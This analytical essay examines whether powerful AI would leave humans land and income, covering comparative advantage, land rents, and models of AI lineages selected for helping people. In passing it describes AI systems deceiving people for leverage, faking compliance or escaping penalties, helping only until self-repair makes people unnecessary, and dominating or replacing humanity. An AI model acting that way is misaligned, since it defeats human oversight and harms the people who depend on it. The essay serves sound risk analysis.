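Suppose an AI system can make 100 designs or do 20 repairs in an hour, while a person can make one design or do one repair. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to do one repair it could make five designs, while the person could make only one. If designs sell for 20 cents each, the AI's owner and the person both gain when the owner pays the person between 20 cents and $1 per repair. Someone who does ten repairs a day can therefore earn up to $10 a day.

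That person also needs food, which takes roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland to grow, about the world average per person. Say a farmer rents that much land for $1 a day and spends another $2 on seed, labour and transport, so a day's food costs $3.

Now suppose that AI companies want the land for solar panels. At 10 watts per square metre, the land would produce 480 kilowatt-hours a day. If the companies can pay 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the land after covering the cost of the panels, they will offer $14.40 a day, and a farmer will have to match that to keep the land.

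| Per person per day | Before AI companies want the land | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest wage | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Rent for the land that feeds one person | $1.00 | $14.40 |
| Other costs of growing food | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Price of food | $3.00 | $16.40 |
| Money left after food | $7.00 | −$6.40 |

The person works as well as before, and both sides still gain from every repair, but the wage no longer buys enough food to live on. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that the weaker party can live on what it earns. Yudkowsky makes this point about horses, whose work was not always worth the hay they ate.

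The result depends on how much the companies can pay for electricity. If they could pay only 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, food would cost $6.80 and the person would still have $3.20 left. An offer of $14.40 is several times what solar developers typically pay for land today, and they would normally use deserts and poor pasture first. Farmland rents would rise that far only if AI became extremely profitable and the cheaper sites ran short.

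Whether a person can afford food depends as much on owning land as on wages. If the person in the example owns the 2,000 square metres, they receive $24.40 a day in rent and wages. After buying food, they have $8 left, as an owner did before AI companies wanted the land, because the extra rent exactly covers the extra cost of food. Most people own no farmland, but a government could tax the rent and share out the money. A 45% tax would cover the $6.40 a day that a person without land is short.

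So people could be poor in a very wealthy world, or comfortable without working, depending on who owns the land and machines and how governments tax them. Ownership and taxes only protect people if the stronger party respects property and pays its taxes. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans often gained more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them, because the land was worth more to Europeans than the labour of the people who lived there.

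### Why people do not trade with ants

We do not hire ants because we share no language with them, which would not stop AI from hiring people. People who doubt that AI would trade with us often cite our failure to trade with ants, but Grace (2023) argues that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects and repairing things in places too small for a hand. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3. Grace estimates that for $5 a day a colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, which is probably cheaper than paying a person to sweep it.

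Grace is probably right about ants, but the example also shows why people might find it harder to earn a living from AI. Ants cost very little to feed and can do things that no machine yet does well. People cost much more to feed, and Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything they do eventually, though perhaps long after it becomes powerful.

Grace adds that even an unskilled creature can sometimes be paid to get out of the way, so that nobody has to kill it. A householder who could talk to ants might offer them honey in the garden if they left the kitchen. But the householder would pay no more than it would cost to get rid of them, and a can of insecticide is cheap. People could demand a high price for moving only if removing them by force would be difficult or costly.

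### Competition among several AI powers

Many people expect several AI systems, run by rival companies or countries, rather than one that controls everything. Some hope these systems would limit each other, so that none could take all the resources and some would be left for people. The many plankton species that coexist in lakes seem to offer a precedent.

However, having many competing groups does not protect a population that all of them use. Many separate groups of people hunted mammoths and moa, and no single group could have saved those animals by holding back.

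Scientific American's essay makes a similar argument about AI. It describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country puts its people's comfort first, while the other spends less on them and more on technology and resources. The second becomes more powerful, may conquer the first, and might eventually decide to do without people altogether.

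The size of the second country's advantage depends on whether the cost of supporting people grows with the economy. Suppose each country starts with an output of 100 and grows each year by 10% of whatever it does not spend on people. If the first always spends 20% of its output on people and the second 5%, the second country's economy is twice as large after 50 years, and the gap keeps widening. But if they spend fixed amounts of 20 and 5 each year, the second country's lead never exceeds 19%, because a fixed cost becomes a smaller share of output as an economy grows.

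The essay's argument is therefore strongest when supporting people takes a large share of what an economy produces, as it does now. If the generous country spent a fixed 70 instead of 20, its rival's economy would eventually be about three times as large as its own. The pressure could also return once growth stopped. Two powers that had divided all the usable land could get more only by taking it from each other or from the people living on it.

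Rival powers could agree to set aside land and income for people, as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Uganda cooperate to protect mountain gorillas. But if any power strong enough to profit from breaking the agreement did so, the others would have a reason to break it too.

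## Does AI's dependence on people protect them?

Powerful AIs would have a much stronger reason to leave people land and income if the AIs needed people's work to keep running. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter published in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Butler predicted that machines would overtake people and keep them much as people keep horses and dogs. He expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to build, feed and repair them.

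Butler also saw that this protection could end, because machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce by themselves. People would want machines to reach that point because self-reproducing machines would be useful. The letter, which is at least partly satirical, ends by calling on people to destroy every machine immediately.

Richards and colleagues gave the argument its modern form in *Noema*, writing that people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people, and that a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity. But people have removed about half of the world's land vegetation despite depending on plants. A superintelligence that depended on people might likewise preserve only as many as it needed, which could be far fewer than all of them.

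### What AI still needs people for

AI needs people least for work it can do on a computer. Lo and Zhao report that in September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. For their own paper, Lo and Zhao devised the framework themselves, then used ChatGPT and Claude to extend the model, derive several results, search the literature and draft text, which they reviewed and edited.

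The physical work still takes many people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, has more than 80,000 employees. It relies on machines sold only by ASML, a Dutch company with more than 40,000 employees. People also build the power plants and data centres, and decide how much to invest in them.

Repair is already partly automatic. In 2024 Meta reported that training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled all but three of these interruptions without significant help from people. But software can only move the work to other machines, and technicians have to replace the broken ones.

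Richards and colleagues expected this dependence to last because robots were improving much more slowly than AI. That gap may be narrowing. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* describes several systems that connect large AI models to robots' cameras and limbs, so some progress in AI now carries over to robots.

Even complete dependence on human work would not protect everyone. If keeping AI running took 100 million people, including those who fed and housed the rest, AI would depend on little more than 1% of humanity. It also might not need these people's informed consent. Müller and colleagues warn that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help those systems gain new abilities, including reproduction. Richards and colleagues considered whether AI might trick people into building power plants for it, and proposed teaching people to resist manipulation,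 as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. Such training would help against crude tricks, but it is a weak defence against an AI that is better at persuading people than they are at noticing it.

### How helping people could work as insurance

Richards and colleagues rely on an AI that understands its own situation. Lo and Zhao ask whether natural selection could make AI helpful even if no AI ever considered the matter. Their argument has four steps:

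1. All the copies of an AI model share the same design and often the same infrastructure, so one fault, attack or power shortage can stop the whole lineage at once.
2. After such a failure, people restore some copies and abandon others.
3. Helping people uses resources that a copy could have spent on multiplying, so helpful copies multiply more slowly in normal times.
4. If people mostly restore the copies that helped them, a lineage with some helpful copies recovers from the failure, while a lineage with none may disappear.

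Helping people therefore works like insurance, in that it is a small disadvantage in most years but prevents ruin in a bad one. Butler left out the fourth step. If people restore every copy equally, all lineages benefit from a healthy humanity whether or not they helped, and those that didn't help grow fastest. In the model, helpful behaviour then disappears even though every AI depends on people.

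When people offer help only after failures, a lineage's long-run growth rate per generation is:

p × ln[(1 − s)H + A + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) × ln[m(1 − cf)]

A generation is one round of training and release, lasting between three months and a year. The symbols mean:

- *f*: the share of copies that help people
- *p*: the chance of a failure in any generation
- *s*: people's accuracy, meaning the chance that they restore a helpful copy (they restore an unhelpful one with chance 1 − s)
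- *H*: the number of copies in the next generation that each restored copy owes to people
- *A*: the number that the lineage can restore for each copy without people
- *m*: the number of copies that an unhelpful copy produces in a normal generation
- *c*: the share of that number which a copy gives up by helping

The first part of the formula covers failures and the second covers normal generations. The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next.

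Suppose a failure occurs once every 20 generations on average, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, people always judge correctly which copies are helpful, and lineages cannot restore themselves. Unhelpful copies double in each normal generation. After a failure, people restore each helpful copy as a single copy. The table shows how four lineages change over 19 normal generations and one failure.

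| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal generation | Copies left after a failure | Final size, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00-fold | None | Extinct |
| 10% | 1.98-fold | 10% | 43,000 times |
| 50% | 1.90-fold | 50% | 99,000 times |
| 100% | 1.80-fold | All | 71,000 times |

The lineage in which half the copies help ends up largest. If all of them help, the lineage gives up more growth than the protection is worth, and if only 10% help, it loses most of its copies in the failure. Under these favourable conditions, natural selection favours a helping share of p/c, up to a maximum of 100%. Here that is 5% divided by 10%, or 50%.

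### When the insurance stops paying

People make mistakes, and AI lineages can learn to restore themselves. Both reduce the share of helpful copies that selection favours:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1)

If the result is negative, selection favours having no helpful copies. The next table uses the same risk of failure and the same loss from helping.

| People's accuracy | Self-restoration, compared with human help | Helpful share that selection favours |
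|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 50% |
| 90% | None | 38% |
| 90% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | None | 0% |

In this example, sustaining helpful behaviour requires people to judge with more than 74% accuracy, even if AI cannot restore itself at all. Once self-restoration reaches 53% of what people provide, even perfect judgement cannot sustain any helpful behaviour. If failures were rarer, at one in 50 generations, these thresholds would tighten to 86% and 20%. More reliable AI would therefore have less need to keep people's support.

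People can also reward helpful AIs before anything fails. If people are right 90% of the time about which AIs help, a reward worth 12.5% of a copy's normal growth is enough in this example to make up for the growth a copy loses by helping, and selection then favours lineages in which every copy helps. This is the most hopeful result in the paper, because customers already pay for useful AI. But they pay for what helps them, which can harm everyone else.

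Lo and Zhao describe three ways in which the insurance could lose its value over time. In one, a lineage may put resources into repairing itself. With 95% accuracy and the same 10% reduction in growth, each unit of growth given up to help people brings nine units of extra restoration after a failure. Once self-repair brings more than nine units for the same sacrifice, selection abruptly stops favouring help. Animals and plants have abandoned partners for the same reason, and American farmers abandoned horses when tractors became better value.

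Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people have a fixed number of repair crews, and self-restoration currently provides 1% as much repair as they do. If the AI population grows 53-fold, each copy gets 1/53 as much human help, and self-restoration reaches the 53% threshold. A population that doubled every generation would grow that much within six generations, or between 18 months and six years. This dilution matters less for software repairs than for hardware repairs, because one software fix can serve any number of copies.

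The third problem is that judging AI takes effort, while the benefits of better-behaved AI go to everyone. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and people tend to leave others to provide public goods. In the example, if careful people judge perfectly and everyone else helps AIs at random, at least 49% of people must be careful before selection favours any helpful behaviour. If careful people gain nothing extra for their trouble, natural selection in the model eliminates them. Laws and budgets change much faster than inherited behaviour, so that isn't the main worry. Governments already pay for public goods such as food inspection, and they could also pay people to judge AI.

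### Why some help may not be enough

Selection favours whatever share of helpful copies makes AI lineages grow fastest, which may be less than people need. In the model, helpful copies raise the growth rate of the human population and unhelpful ones lower it. Both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If there is no limit to how strong they can become, people need the helpful share to exceed:

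harm / (benefit + harm)

If an unhelpful copy does as much harm as a helpful one does good, more than half of the copies must help to keep the human population from shrinking. In the case with 90% accuracy and 20% self-restoration, selection favours a helpful share of only 14%. Some AIs would keep helping people indefinitely, but the human population would still shrink to zero. An observer who saw the helpful AIs could easily mistake this for a stable partnership.

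The outcome is different if AI cannot restore itself at all. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer copies, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. With fewer AIs doing harm, people recover. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the two populations rise and fall in turn, much like predators and prey.

This result comes closest to confirming Butler's conjecture, but it does not rule out human extinction. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers do not shrink permanently towards zero, but their equations allow fractions of a person. A real population could fall so low that it died out before the AIs collapsed. People who came to rely on AI for everything might also forget how to repair it. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao suppose that only people who can manage without AI have children when it fails. If keeping that ability reduces their offspring by 30% in normal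 times, and AI fails in one human generation out of ten, selection favours a mix in which only a third of people keep it.

If AI can partly restore itself, the result can depend on luck. A growing human population can offer more help, which encourages AI to be helpful, but a growing AI population makes any shortage of helpful behaviour more harmful. In 52% of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened, helpful behaviour reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Early failures could save people by slowing the growth of AI until human help became valuable enough to encourage that behaviour.

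### What the model assumes

Nobody has measured the quantities in these formulas. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of failures that eliminate every AI copy except those people restore, so the value of the insurance is a guess. They tried 400,000 combinations of plausible values, assuming that AI did not restore itself and received no rewards in normal times. Helpful behaviour reached the level people needed in 2.4% of the combinations. With rewards worth 20% of normal growth, the figure rose to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose, so they are not probabilities that people will survive.

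Most of the results also assume that AI lineages quickly reach the behaviour that selection favours. In simulations of what happens after people stop controlling which AIs multiply, this typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, which is at least three centuries. AI companies could redesign their models thousands of times in that period, so their decisions may matter more than the slow selection modelled in the equations.

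The copies in the model also act independently. If all the copies in a lineage acted together, the lineage couldn't spread its risks, so selection would usually favour either complete helpfulness or none. More importantly, the AIs in the model do not plan. A capable AI that foresaw a failure might help people until it could repair itself and then stop, without waiting for selection to change it.

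Even with these doubts, AI's dependence on people gives it a reason to help them only if people give more support to the AIs that help. To do that, people need to be able to tell which AIs are helping and to have something that AI can't easily get elsewhere.

### Mutualism with rules

Somyajit Chakraborty's *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* relies on institutions to keep the relationship fair. It proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which both sides benefit and people can challenge or reverse what AI does. Its mathematical model tracks physical, psychological and social effects together. In simulations, moderate governance led to stable coexistence with almost no domination. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination, leave both sides stuck with small benefits, or prevent useful development.

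Lo and Zhao similarly find that penalties for unhelpful AIs can be too weak to work, or so strong that they favour AIs that fake compliance or escape. They also find that any improvement may fade once controls end. The two models differ mainly in their assumptions. Chakraborty includes governance as a stabilising force, which shows what good rules might achieve if people kept enforcing them, but Lo and Zhao's analysis of public goods gives a reason to doubt that people would do so.

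### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Some biologists think dependence could go much further and join people and AI into a single evolutionary individual, a unit that reproduces and undergoes natural selection as a whole. Cells and their mitochondria became such a unit. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI could do the same if children inherited their parents' AI as well as their genes. This would only require copying the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. Families whose combination of genes and AI worked well would then leave more descendants.

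Rainey and Hochberg (2025) develop the idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* They compare it to the origin of complex cells, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* To count as an individual, combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

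Today's AI mostly fails that test. When a company updates its assistant for all its users, it replaces the parents' version and the child's at the same time, so there is little for a family to pass on. AI also reproduces much faster than people do, with Lo and Zhao estimating 25 to 120 AI generations for each human one. Mitochondria can spread only when their host cells reproduce, but an AI that spreads through sales or by copying itself does not need its users to have children.

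Joining could also reduce people's autonomy. A press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, quotes the observation that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy". People might survive as part of something larger, as mitochondria have, with as little control over what it did. They might not share its thoughts either. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) points out that a shared evolutionary unit need not have a shared mind, and finds no evidence yet that any person and AI have formed one.

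*Cognition spaces* (2026) raises a related concern about ideas. For most of history, ideas could last and spread only through human minds and institutions, so they had to suit people to some extent. AI gives them another way to last and spread. Ideas that don't benefit people could then become more influential, and pairs of people and AIs could evolve under pressures that people struggle to understand.

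In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect a different kind of transition, in which the new evolutionary unit is AI alone, without people. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AIs reproduce and compete in an open environment. Only the breeder scenarios preserve the dependence that Butler described. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports Szathmáry's warning that in ecosystem scenarios AI could replace people or at least dominate them.

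The three researchers therefore want AI's reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control. The law would then keep AI dependent on people even after it no longer needed them. This would work only if every country and company with capable AI accepted the restriction, including those that could gain most by letting AI build more of itself.
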